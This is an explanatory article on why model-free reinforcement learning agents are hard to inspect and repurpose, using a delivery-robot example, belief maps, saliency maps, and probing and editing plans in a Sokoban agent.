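# Why model-free agents are hard to inspect and repurpose

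## What a trained model-free agent contains

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. Engineers use it to train game players, robot controllers and language models. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics text, first divides the methods into model-based and model-free. A model-based agent has a model of its environment, a component that predicts what will happen if the agent takes a given action. A model-free agent has no such component, and training adjusts its actions, or its estimates of how much reward each action will lead to, directly from experience.

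Model-free agents can become very good at the task their designers trained them on. But someone who receives a finished agent will have trouble predicting what it is about to do or getting it to do something else. Much of this difficulty comes from what training stores and what it discards.

### A delivery robot and the basic terms

For example, a delivery robot might work in a building with one junction, two halls and three depots. From the junction, s0, the robot can turn left into hall s1, which leads only to depot A, or right into hall s2. From s2, a left turn leads to depot B and a right turn to depot C. A delivery earns 10 at A, 5 at B and nothing at C. The robot receives the reward on its second move, which ends the trip.

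A *state* is a full description of the situation at one step, here the robot's position, and an *action* is a move available to the agent in that state. The *transition function* gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. In this building every probability is 0 or 1, so a left turn at s0 always ends in s1. The *reward function* gives the agent a number for each step, and training adjusts the agent to make the total as large as possible. This example assumes that the robot observes its state directly, which real robots seldom do. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length survey of the field, points out that a camera image of a door could fit many places in a building.

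The *discount factor*, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward for each step of delay. The agent maximises r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where r₀ is the reward for the next move. In the survey's example, γ is 0.99, and a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17, so the agent prefers the quicker route. One can also read 1 − γ as the chance that the interaction ends at the next step. For the delivery robot, γ is 0.9.

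A *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps what the agent observes to an action. The *Q-value* of an action in a state, Q(s, a), is the total discounted reward expected after taking that action and then following the policy.

With a map of the building, anyone can work out the robot's Q-values by starting at the depots and going backwards. In the halls the reward is one move away, so Q(s1, forward) = 10, Q(s2, left) = 5 and Q(s2, right) = 0. The first move earns nothing and puts the robot one step from its reward:

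Q(s0, left) = 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9

Q(s0, right) = 0 + 0.9 × max(5, 0) = 4.5

The second line uses the maximum because a robot that acts well from s2 onwards will pick depot B. The best policy at the junction is to turn left, since 9 is more than 4.5.

### The Q-learning update

That calculation needed the transition function. Without knowing that a left turn leads to s1, nobody could have put the 10 in the right place. Q-learning, a standard model-free algorithm, reaches the same numbers without a map. The agent keeps a table with one entry for each pair of state and action, starts with every entry at zero, moves about, and corrects one entry after each step. Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, write the correction in essentially this form:

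Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s is the state the agent was in, a is the action it took, r is the reward it received and s′ is the state it reached. The term max Q(s′, a′) is the largest entry in the table for s′, which is the current estimate of the best value available from that state. Discounting this value and adding r gives a new estimate of the action's value, and subtracting the old entry gives the error. The step size α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of that error each update corrects. A small α averages over many visits, which matters when the same action in the same state can lead to different states.

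Suppose α is 0.5 and the robot goes left. On the first trip, the move from s0 to s1 changes nothing, because the reward is 0 and the entry for s1 is still 0. The move from s1 to the depot raises Q(s1, forward) from 0 to 5. On the second trip, Q(s0, left) becomes 0.5 × 0.9 × 5 = 2.25, and Q(s1, forward) rises to 7.5. After the third trip, they are 4.5 and 8.75. With further trips, they converge to 9 and 10.

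The algorithm uses the observed next state, s′, only to choose which row of the table to look up. It then writes a number, such as 2.25, into the table, without recording that a left turn led to s1. At the following step, the program overwrites s′ with a new state. The table generally doesn't record the rewards either. The entry 10 for s1 equals a reward only because the trip ends there, while the 9 at the junction doesn't correspond to any reward in the building.

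Q-learning uses samples from the environment in place of a transition function. The exact equation for the optimal Q-values averages over all possible next states, weighted by their probabilities. Q-learning instead updates on whichever next state occurs, and over many updates these samples approximate the average. The method therefore works even where nobody could write down the probabilities.

It also means that the table depends on where the agent went. After its second trip, the robot has 2.25 for left and 0 for right, so if it always took the higher entry, it would never turn right. A common remedy is to act at random on a small fraction of steps. With enough random turns, Q(s0, right) settles at 4.5. The entry for depot C stays at 0 throughout, and the table doesn't show whether the robot learned that value by going there or never updated it.

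Large problems have too many states for a table, so deep Q-learning trains a neural network to output the Q-values. It also keeps a *replay buffer* of past steps, each consisting of the state, the action, the reward and the next state. The program can use a recorded next state in many updates before deleting it, but each update makes only a small change to the weights of a network that outputs nothing except Q-values.

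### Actor-critic training

In Q-learning the policy is implicit, because the agent takes whichever action has the highest Q-value. Other methods represent the policy as a separate network and adjust it directly. Many of these also train a second network, called the *critic*, to estimate future reward. The policy network is then called the *actor*.

A widely used example is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), introduced at OpenAI by Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) ranks it among the most popular on-policy algorithms, which learn only from steps taken by the current policy. In each round of training, the actor runs in the environment for a fixed number of steps. The algorithm then computes an *advantage* for each action taken, which is how much better the outcome was than the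 critic had estimated. It makes several passes over this batch of steps, raising the probability of actions with a positive advantage, lowering that of the others, and correcting the critic's estimates. It then collects a new batch with the updated policy.

Suppose the delivery robot's actor turns left or right with equal probability and always continues from s2 to depot B. An accurate critic will value the junction at 6.75, the average of 9 for a left turn and 4.5 for a right turn. Turning left then has an advantage of 2.25 and turning right has an advantage of −2.25, so the update makes left turns more likely. PPO limits how far the update goes on one batch. At the usual setting of 0.2, the objective stops rewarding increases in the probability of a left turn once it has risen by a fifth, from 0.5 to 0.6. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best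 result gets 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with the limit and −0.39 without it, though a very bad result on a single task pulled the second average below zero.

The actor learns action probabilities, and the critic learns one number per state. Neither outputs a next state. *Reinforcement Learning* has a table that shows the same pattern across popular algorithms. Q-learning learns Q-values, PPO learns a policy and advantages, and soft actor-critic learns a policy and Q-values. Only the model-based entry lists the probabilities of next states.

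### What remains on disk

The person who receives a trained agent receives files, and it is worth knowing which. Stable Baselines3's *On saving and loading*, part of the documentation of an open-source library of these algorithms, describes the archive that the library writes. It holds:

- the network weights
- the state of the optimiser, the routine that adjusts the weights during training
- settings such as the learning rate, the exploration schedule, and the permitted observations and actions
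- some additional variables, and a record of the software versions

The saved agent has no entry for a transition function or a reward function. The reward function is normally part of the environment's code. One of the library's training methods relabels old steps with new goals. An agent trained this way will load only if the user also supplies the environment, because the method has to call the environment's reward function.

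A saved agent may not include everything that existed during training. According to Stable Baselines3's *Examples*, the library leaves the replay buffer out of the archive by default because a buffer of images can take up several gigabytes. Whoever trained the agent has to save the buffer with a separate command. PPO never has a long-lived buffer. If a replay buffer was saved, it is the nearest thing to a record of how the environment behaves, and can partly substitute for a model.

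The critic is also not needed once training is over. Only the policy's own layers, and any it shares with the critic, affect the action, so a developer can ship the actor alone and the robot will behave exactly as before. But according to the documentation, a policy saved by itself cannot be trained further, which makes it harder to change later. Someone with a trained agent may therefore have anything from a full archive with a buffer to a single network that turns observations into motor commands. In the robotics experiments of Schulman and colleagues, that network had two hidden layers of 64 units each.

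### The model-based alternative

*Reinforcement Learning* describes a model-based agent as one that first learns the transition and reward functions and then computes a policy from them. It may compute the policy by working backwards, as in the calculation of the 9 and the 4.5, or by searching ahead from the current state. In practice, designers often alternate between improving the model and improving the policy. Some algorithms skip learning the model and start from one that the designers supply, such as the rules of chess.

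For the delivery robot the contents of the two kinds of agent fit side by side.

| State and action | Model-free agent: Q-value | Model-based agent: next state | Model-based agent: reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| s0, left | 9 | s1 | 0 |
| s0, right | 4.5 | s2 | 0 |
| s1, forward | 10 | depot A | 10 |
| s2, left | 5 | depot B | 5 |
| s2, right | 0 | depot C | 0 |

With the last two columns, the owner can find where a right turn followed by a left turn ends by reading two rows, which lead to s2 and then depot B. The owner can also change one column without changing the other. If a delivery to A is now worth only 2, the owner edits one reward and repeats the backward calculation. The value of left becomes 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and the value of right stays at 4.5, so the robot turns right without making any new trips. If a hall is blocked, the owner changes one transition.

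But a learned model contains errors, which carry over into any policy computed from it. When an accurate model is hard to build, learning actions directly may work better, even though model-free methods often need far more interaction with the environment to find a good policy.

The line between the two is also less clear than it looks in the table. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, defines model-free learning as learning a policy or value function without *explicitly* constructing a model that predicts the environment. Zhu adds that acting well often requires a policy to capture something of how the environment works, so the policy may contain a model implicitly. "Model-free" therefore describes how designers built and trained the agent, without specifying what its weights encode. Conversely, designers can use a model to generate training experience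 for a policy and then release the policy without the model. Whoever receives that policy is no better off than someone with a model-free agent.

### Two questions for the holder

Someone who has the robot's saved Q-values or its policy network, but neither a map of the building nor the code that computed the rewards, will want to know what the agent expects to happen when it turns left. "Expects" refers here to the future states that went into the number 9. Yau and colleagues call the Q-value a "bottleneck on the information exposed", since it measures how good an action is but doesn't show how or why. How much of the missing information can this person recover from the values, the network's internals or watching the robot drive?

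The holder will also want to know whether the agent's goal can be changed. Depot A may close, deliveries to C may become urgent, or a safety officer may put hall s1 off limits, and retraining from scratch could be expensive or impossible. The holder would first want to be sure what the current goal is. The reward function is not enough to determine this, because in unfamiliar situations an agent can competently pursue a goal other than the one its designers trained it for, a failure called goal misgeneralisation.

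## Reading expected outcomes from the agent's values

Anyone with a map of the building can see that the robot's value of 9 for a left turn comes from a delivery worth 10, one step away. Someone who has the agent but not the map or the reward code cannot rule out other explanations. The robot might earn 9 immediately for turning left. It might have a 50% chance of earning 20 on the following move, since 0.9 × 0.5 × 20 is also 9. Or it might drive around forever earning 0.9 a move, which totals 0.9 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 9.

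In an example from *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024), a drone can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. With a discount factor of 0.95, the Q-value is 3.26 for up and 3.52 for down. The values are close, although one route gives a single reward at the end and the other gives one at every step. The Q-value is the sum of the discounted rewards, and nobody can recover the separate rewards from that sum.

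### The value-ambiguity theorem

Yau and colleagues formalized this kind of ambiguity by proving that if an environment has more than one optimal policy, no method can work out from a finished agent's values which future states the agent expects.

The proof is a small counterexample. An agent starts at the root of a tree and moves to an upper or lower node, earning no reward. At either node, one action earns 2, the other earns 1, and the episode ends. With no discounting, both first moves have a Q-value of 2, so there are two optimal routes. The root's value is 2 whichever route the agent is going to take, so an investigator who sees only that value cannot tell which route it will be.

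The proof depends on the tie, so its counterexample doesn't apply to the delivery robot, whose values of 9 and 4.5 differ. But someone who has these values but no map still cannot interpret the 9, so the ambiguity extends beyond the cases the theorem covers.

The proof also assumes that the investigator has only the agent's values. Someone who has the full table of Q-values for the tree and also knows where each move leads can tell what follows a move to the upper node, because the table gives 2 for one action there and 1 for the other. They would only need to find out how the agent breaks the tie at the root, which depends on a line of code. Yau and colleagues conclude that no after-the-fact method could produce explanations of this kind, but their proof supports this only for methods that use values alone. One example they give is a program that predicts an agent's behaviour from that of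 earlier agents with similar Q-values.

### Working backwards from accurate values

A holder who has a map as well as the values can learn a good deal. Rearranging the equation for optimal Q-values gives the expected immediate reward:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − 0.9 × (expected best Q-value in the next state)

For a left turn at s0, this gives 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0. In hall s1 the next move ends the trip, so there is no later value to subtract and the reward is 10. The holder now knows that the turn earns nothing and that the reward comes at the end of the hall. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) sets out the general result that, for a fixed policy, a known transition function and a discount factor below 1, each reward function corresponds to exactly one set of Q-values, and either can be calculated from the other.

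Someone who knows the rewards but has no map can use the same equation to find the next state. In *Inferring Transition Dynamics from Value Functions*, Adamczyk (2025) subtracts the reward from the Q-value and divides by the discount factor, which gives the value of the next state. For a left turn, (9 − 0) ÷ 0.9 = 10, and s1 is the only state with a value of 10. For a right turn, the result is 5, which identifies s2. When Adamczyk tested this on a small problem with precisely computed values, the method found the correct next state for every state-action pair.

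The method requires that each action always leads to the same next state and that no two states have the same value. The depots in the robot's building don't meet the second requirement. All three have a value of 0 because the trip ends there, so the calculation cannot show which depot a hall leads to. If depot B also gave a reward of 10, the two halls would have equal values as well. Adamczyk suggests using several sets of values for the same environment, such as those of agents trained on different rewards, and keeping only the next states that fit all of them.

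Given the agent's values, one can calculate the reward from the transition function, and often the transition function from the reward. Someone who has only the values has one equation for each action and two unknowns, the reward and the transition function.

### Errors in learned values

These calculations assume that the values satisfy the equation, and learned values often don't. After the second trip of the training run described earlier, the robot's table held 2.25 for turning left and 7.5 for hall s1. The rearranged equation gives 2.25 − 0.9 × 7.5 = −4.5, as if turning left carried a penalty. The true reward is 0, and the error is entirely due to stopping training before the values converged.

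A neural network's values have errors even after long training. If each value is wrong by at most ε, the inferred reward can be wrong by as much as 1.9ε at the robot's discount factor. The problem is worse in longer tasks, because each reward is small compared with the values. An agent that earns 1 per step with a discount factor of 0.99 has values near 100. If those values are wrong by up to 1%, the inferred reward could be anything from −0.99 to 2.99.

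Adamczyk derives a similar limit for next states. At the robot's junction, the closest competing values are 10 for s1 and 9 for s0, so every estimate would have to be within about 0.24 of the true value to guarantee that the holder identifies the right next state. The holder can learn nothing about the reward from an entry that training never updated, and the 0 for depot C may be such an entry. A PPO critic has no separate values for actions, so the holder can at best use it to compute a reward averaged over the actions that the policy takes.

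### What will happen and what the agent learned to expect

Someone with access to the building, or to a good simulator, could ignore the agent's values, make the robot turn left and watch where it goes. This is the best way to find out what will happen, but it may not show what the agent learned to expect.

Suppose builders reroute hall s1 to depot C after the robot is trained. In a simulation of the new building, the robot turns left, arrives at C and earns nothing. Its stored value for a left turn is still 9, which it learned from trips to depot A. The simulation correctly predicts where the parcel will end up, but the robot turned left because of those earlier trips to A.

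Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, make a related distinction between outcomes, which are the consequences of an agent's behaviour, and predictions, which are estimates of those consequences by the agent or an observer. In their example, a self-driving vehicle passes road signs that give the direction and distance to its destination. The vehicle uses the direction and ignores the distance, so the distance on the sign has no effect on the length of the trip, but an observer can use it to predict that length. Beechey and colleagues argue that earlier work often mixed up outcomes and predictions, which left it unclear what was being explained.

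Methods that rely on observed behaviour are on the outcome side of this distinction. Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024), in *Intention-aware policy graphs*, record which actions an agent takes in each of a set of simplified states and where those actions lead. They use the resulting graph to answer questions such as what the agent is trying to do and how it will do it, without access to its network or reward. For the rerouted robot, a graph made after the building work would show left turns leading to depot C.

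Yau and colleagues list several other reasons a simulation and the learned values may disagree. The environment may be random, the learning algorithm may have a systematic bias, or the agent may have learned from a replay buffer that doesn't represent the environment well.

### Belief maps

Yau and colleagues' remedy is to record the expected states while the agent is learning its values. Next to each Q-value, the program keeps a belief map, H(s, a), with one entry for every state and action that might follow. Each entry is the number of times the agent expects to visit that state and take that action, discounted by delay. Whenever the program updates a Q-value, it also updates the corresponding map:

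H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α [ 1(s, a) + γ H(s′, a*) − H(s, a) ]

Here 1(s, a) is a map with a 1 for the current state and action and 0 everywhere else, and a* is the action with the highest Q-value in the next state. The rule is the Q-learning update with a count of visits in place of the reward.

On the robot's first trip, with α at 0.5, the map for hall s1 gets an entry of 0.5 for driving forward. On the second trip, the map for turning left at s0 gains 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225 visits to that step. Multiplying by the reward of 10 gives 2.25, which equals the Q-value at that point in training. With further trips the entry converges to 0.9, and 0.9 × 10 = 9.

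By the consistency theorem, multiplying each entry of a belief map by the matching reward and adding up the results gives the Q-value after every update, provided that the Q-values and belief maps all start at zero and the reward depends only on the state and action. The proof is by induction. The sum and the Q-value are both zero at the start, and each update changes them by the same amount. If the maps start from random numbers instead, the sum and the Q-value can differ at first, though the maps still converge to the right counts.

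A belief map distinguishes between futures that a Q-value of 9 lumps together.

| What follows a left turn | Reward | Entry for the rewarded step | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A certain reward immediately | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| A certain reward one step later | 10 | 0.9 | 9 |
| A 50% chance of a reward one step later | 20 | 0.45 | 9 |

Each entry still combines probability with delay. With a discount factor of 0.9, an entry of 0.81 could mean a certain visit two steps away or a 90% chance of a visit one step away. Yau and colleagues set the discount factor to 1 in their blackjack and cartpole experiments, so each entry there is the expected number of visits.

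The maps are also large, because the total number of entries is the square of the number of state-action combinations. The robot has five combinations, so its five Q-values need 25 map entries. For bigger problems, a second neural network can learn the maps. In cartpole, the belief-map network has 648 outputs, compared with two for the Q-value network.

The consistency guarantee does not hold for neural networks. Their weights start out random, so consistency already fails before the first update. The induction step also fails, because one adjustment of the weights changes the outputs for many states at once, and changes them differently in the two networks. Yau and colleagues expect a well-trained map network to be approximately right, but they warn that it could attribute the wrong intention to an agent and that someone might then make a harmful correction.

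All of this has to happen during training, so it doesn't help someone who receives a finished agent without a map. If the replay buffer survives, that person could apply the update rule to the stored steps while keeping the Q-values fixed. This would estimate where the policy leads according to the steps still in the buffer, which may not be the steps that produced the Q-values.

### Blackjack, cartpole and taxi

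Yau and colleagues tested belief maps on three standard problems. The first was a simplified blackjack in which the player can only take another card or stop. Winning depends on the dealer's hidden cards, so they added states for going bust, winning, tying and losing. This made the reward depend on the state, as the theorem requires. They trained the agent for 500,000 games. When it held 10 against a dealer's 7, the map for taking a card was faint at low totals and peaked at 20. This fits an agent that keeps taking cards until its total is high.

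They also deliberately trained an agent badly by using a small, fixed replay buffer. It played too cautiously, stopping early. For a hand of 7 against a dealer's 5, its belief map gave more weight to going bust after taking a card than the well-trained agent's map did. No single card can take a 7 past 21, so those busts must come from later draws. The map showed the exaggerated bust frequency that the agent had learned, which explains its caution, whereas a simulation of the real game would have produced the true frequency. Of the three tests, this is the clearest case of a belief map adding something that simulation could not.

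In cartpole, an agent moves a cart left and right to keep a pole upright. Here the belief map and the simulation disagreed for a harmless reason. The physics is deterministic, so a simulation from the same starting point always follows the same path. But the researchers had divided the continuous measurements into 162 coarse states, and the coarse state alone doesn't determine which path the agent is on, so the belief map was spread over many states. The Q-values they reconstructed from the maps matched the agent's except for rounding errors.

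In the taxi problem, an agent collects a passenger on a small grid and drives to a destination. Early in a trip, the map showed several possible routes overlaid, including the way out and the way back, and later it narrowed to the shortest route. The researchers subtracted the map for one action from the map for another to see how the agent expected their outcomes to differ. In one state, the two best actions led to separate routes of equal value, so the ambiguity in the theorem occurs in practice. In another, the second-best action would have left the taxi stuck where it was. A deep Q-learning agent gave similar but fuzzier maps.

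These are small problems, and most of the evidence is pictures that the researchers interpreted themselves. Towers and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody had shown that belief maps scale to complex environments. Yau and colleagues suggest recording expected concepts instead of individual states. A chess program's map might then have one entry for pinning a knight, rather than one for every position in which that happens.

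### The successor representation

Belief maps are close to the *successor representation*, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993. *Hierarchical Active Inference using Successor Representations* (2026) defines it as a table whose entries give the expected discounted number of future visits to one state when starting from another. Multiplying the table by the rewards gives the value of each state. A belief map does the same for state-action pairs, and Yau and colleagues add a guarantee that it matches the Q-values throughout training.

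*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) places methods such as the successor representation between value functions and ordinary models of the environment. A value function covers the distant future, but only in terms of reward. An ordinary model predicts states, but less accurately the further ahead it is used. The successor representation predicts which states the agent will reach under one particular policy, even many steps ahead. An agent with a belief map of this kind is therefore no longer purely model-free, although it doesn't consult the map when choosing an action. Since the map keeps visits separate from rewards, designers also use it to compute values for new rewards.

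### Splitting the value by reward

A less demanding option is to record the rewards that the agent expects but not the states. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) describes one such method, reward decomposition, which Juozapaitis and colleagues used in 2019. The designers divide the reward into types that people understand, and the agent learns a separate Q-value for each type.

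Suppose the robot's reward had instead been a delivery fee minus a penalty for battery use. Depot A would have a fee of 12 and a penalty of 2, and depot B would have a fee of 6 and a penalty of 1. The totals would still be 10 and 5.

| Action at s0 | Delivery fee | Battery cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 10.8 | −1.8 | 9 |
| Right | 5.4 | −0.9 | 4.5 |
| Difference | 5.4 | −0.9 | 4.5 |

The bottom row shows that the robot turns left because the higher fee outweighs the extra battery use. Juozapaitis and colleagues also produce a shorter explanation that leaves out differences that aren't needed to justify the action. But neither version shows where or when the robot will earn the fee. Yau and colleagues regard the method as complementary to theirs, since a program could split the Q-value by state and reward type at once.

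Towers and colleagues split the value by time. Their network outputs the expected discounted reward for each of the next N steps, plus one total for all later steps. For the robot's left turn, the outputs would be 0 for the first step and 9 for the second, which rules out an immediate reward of 9. The outputs would be the same for a certain reward of 10 and a 50% chance of 20, which have the same expected value. To tell these apart, the holder would need to know the size of the reward.

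An advantage of this method is that it can start from an agent that is already trained. Towers and colleagues took published agents for three Atari games, Breakout, Space Invaders and Ms. Pacman. They trained new networks to imitate these agents and to predict when rewards would arrive, and the new networks scored nearly as well as the originals. The process uses a replay buffer from the original agent. It also produces a different agent, so the new agent's predictions are evidence about the original only to the extent that the two have learned the same thing.

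### Saliency maps

Most attempts to explain an agent's actions don't deal with the future. In a review of more than 250 papers published up to 2024, Saulières counted 31 works that explain an action by its expected outcomes and 54 that explain it by the features of the current situation that influenced it. The most common technique among those 54 is the *saliency map*, a picture that highlights the parts of an image that matter most to the network. One way to make one is to blur a small patch of the image, measure how much the network's output changes, and repeat across the image. In an actor-critic agent, the actor and the critic each have a separate map.

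These maps can suggest things that are hard to guess from watching the agent play. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) examined an agent that beat the built-in opponent at Pong, a simple tennis game, more than 95% of the time. The agent's saliency map highlighted its own paddle and almost nothing else as the ball approached, then only the ball after the agent had hit a winning shot.

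A later Pong experiment showed how misleading saliency maps can be. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) trained agents whose maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looks reasonable because all three matter in the game. But the opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down, with a correlation above 99%, so an agent can position its own paddle by watching the opponent's. When the researchers made the opponent invisible while it kept playing, the agents' scores fell to the level of random play, even though the ball was still visible.

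Delfosse and colleagues found the problem by building a second kind of agent, which acts on named quantities such as the distance between two objects. They converted its policy into a decision tree and saw that it compared the heights of the two paddles. After they removed the opponent from that agent's inputs, it could play both versions of the game. The saliency map had correctly marked the opponent's paddle as important but had not shown that the agent was using it as a substitute for the ball.

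An invisible opponent makes for an unfamiliar image, which might confuse any network. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) accept that a lower score on a harder or stranger game proves little. They therefore tested agents on about 30 variations of 17 Atari games, most of them simplifications, such as a version of Pong in which the opponent stands still after returning the ball. Every type of agent scored lower overall, while human players adapted far better. This makes it more likely that the agents rely on shortcuts, though the size of the drop varied widely between types of agent.

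Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, collected 46 claims about agents that researchers had based on saliency maps in 11 papers, and found that only three of the claims had support from further experiments. In their own experiments with Amidar, a maze game, the maps highlighted the displayed score, which suggested that the agent was using it as a guide. They changed the score on the screen in four ways, including freezing it and replacing it with random numbers. The agent played worse by differing amounts, but the maps hardly changed. They recommend using saliency maps to form hypotheses about an agent, then testing those hypotheses by changing the game.

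## Recovering predictions from the network and from behaviour

A belief map exists only if someone recorded it during training, and a saliency map covers only the current image. Someone who receives a finished agent can still look for predictions in the network's activations, the numbers that its layers compute on the way to an action. They can also study the agent's behaviour by giving it carefully chosen tasks and working out from its choices what it must know about the environment.

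### Probing a Sokoban agent

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player walks around a small warehouse and pushes boxes onto marked targets. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there. Playing well requires looking ahead because one careless move can make a level impossible to finish.

In 2019, Guez and colleagues introduced a model-free agent that rivals model-based agents at Sokoban. Its network is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. The agent solves more levels if it has to stand still for a few steps first, as if it used the time to plan. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues trained a DRC agent for 250 million steps and tested whether it plans.

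The agent observes an 8-by-8 board with four boxes and four targets. Its network has three layers, and each layer has a memory that stores 32 numbers for each square of the board. Before every move, the network runs through all three layers three times, and each pass is called a *tick*.

To search the memory, the researchers used probes, small classifiers that learn to read a concept from activations. They first had to guess which concepts a planning agent would store. In Sokoban, what happens on a square depends only on the squares next to it, so they expected a plan to consist of facts about single squares. They chose two:

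- whether the agent will step onto this square later in the episode and, if so, from which direction it will next arrive
- whether the agent will push a box off this square later and, if so, in which direction the next push will go

For each concept, the possible answers are up, down, left, right and never. The right answer can't be known until the episode is over, so a probe that gets it right is predicting what will happen in the episode.

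The smallest probes read the 32 numbers that one layer holds for one square. Each probe has 32 weights for each of the five answers, or 160 parameters, too few to work out a route by itself. As a check, the researchers trained baseline probes that read the board instead of the network's memory. They used 3,000 episodes for training and 1,000 on other levels for testing.

The right answer for most squares is "never", so a probe that always gave that answer would usually be correct. Bush and colleagues therefore used the macro F1 score. For each answer, F1 combines how often the probe is right when it gives that answer with how many of the relevant squares it finds. Macro F1 is the average over the five answers, and a perfect probe scores 1. Averaging the published scores for each answer gives these results for the smallest probes:

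| What the probe reads | Where the agent will step | Where it will push boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Layer 2 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Layer 3 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| The board | 0.23 | 0.25 |

A baseline probe of this size takes only the contents of the square itself as input, so it was bound to do badly. A larger version with 1,440 parameters, which covers a 3-by-3 patch, roughly doubled the baseline scores, to 0.46 and 0.52, but raised the scores for layer 3 only to 0.90 and 0.94. The network therefore keeps most of its information about a square at the matching position in its memory.

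### How the plans form

Bush and colleagues drew the probes' predictions as arrows on the board. The arrows mostly joined up into routes from boxes to targets. From one tick to the next, the routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, often several at a time. In one level, the first route took a box down a short corridor, where it would have blocked the agent's way to another box. Within a few ticks, a longer route that worked had replaced it. The agent also changed its routes when the researchers added or removed walls partway through an episode.

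These are selected examples, many from levels the researchers built to make the plans easy to see. They also measured the effect over 1,000 episodes by making the agent stand still for its first five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks. The probes' scores rose over those ticks, so the stored plan came closer to what the agent later did. The agent's ability to benefit from extra time developed in the same period of training as the two concepts.

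Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. Their definition omits the usual requirement of an explicit model. The evidence for evaluation is the weakest of the three, because it consists mainly of observations that bad routes disappear from the agent's plans.

### Changing the plan

A probe can be accurate even if the network doesn't use the information the probe reads. In the Pong experiment described earlier, the opponent's paddle followed the ball almost perfectly, so a probe for the ball's height would probably have scored well even on an agent that was following the paddle instead. To find out whether the network uses the information, researchers have to change it inside the network and see whether the agent's behaviour changes to match.

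For each answer, a trained probe has a list of 32 weights, which Bush and colleagues could add to the network's memory for a square:

new memory = old memory + weights for the chosen answer

If the network uses the concept, it should now act as if that answer were true. The researchers built 200 levels with a short and a long path to the boxes, and another 200 with a short and a long route for pushing one box. Left alone, the agent takes the short way. The researchers added the weights for "never" to the squares along the short way and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long way. An intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level the long way. For comparison, they repeated the experiment with random weights of similar size.

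| Layer changed | Agent's path: probe weights | Agent's path: random weights | Box's route: probe weights | Box's route: random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random weights succeeded surprisingly often, and their success rates varied widely between sets. Simply disturbing the short route may explain part of the effect, especially for boxes at layer 1, but the gap at layer 3 is too large for disturbance alone to explain.

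In another test, the researchers used the same method to improve the agent's play. They built 200 levels with a box next to a target at the mouth of a corridor that contains another box. Pushing the first box onto the target immediately seals off the corridor. The agent solved most of these levels when it had extra time to compute, but none without it. Adding the right piece of the plan to its memory let it solve levels without the extra time, but only at some layers.

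Someone who has received an agent can use an accurate probe alone to forecast what it will do in familiar situations. Interventions let them test whether the agent also acts on what the probe reads. If it does, they can change the plan and have better grounds for calling it the agent's own expectation. Other researchers have used similar interventions on a maze-solving network to study its goal.

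The edits work less well on harder levels. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own DRC agent and tested it on difficult standard levels. Their box probe predicted moves up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy, but their attempts to change the direction of a box succeeded only 49.3% of the time. The rate was 82.5% when they counted a success if at least one of the three other directions worked without obviously ruining the level. For the agent's own steps, the figures were 7.1% and 20.7%, even though the probe for those steps had an F1 score of 0.72. When they stopped intervening, the agent usually formed a better plan and followed it.

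Taufeeque and colleagues also looked for signs that the agent compares the values of rival plans, and found none. They concluded, with low confidence, that it improves a single plan rather than searching among several.

### From probes to weights

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) showed that most of the plan can be read without a probe. The three layers have 96 *channels*, each holding one number per square. The researchers inspected every channel and found 59 that store routes. In a channel for moving boxes right, for example, a high number on a square means that a box there will go right.

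To check these labels, they erased what the 59 channels had carried over from the previous step, and the agent's success rate fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. Editing the channels directly steered the agent better than editing through probes. Direct edits succeeded 86.3% of the time for boxes and 53.2% for the agent's own steps, compared with 82.5% and 20.7% for probes. The probes had given weight to some channels that only correlated with the plan.

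The researchers then examined the weights that connect each square to its neighbours. In a channel for moving right, these weights pass activity from a square to the one on its right. Other weights pass it in the opposite direction, so routes can grow backwards from targets. Obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a route and erase it. Where two routes compete for the same square, the stronger suppresses the weaker. This gives some support to the idea that the agent chooses between plans, though the choice depends partly on which route connects first and on biases in the weights.

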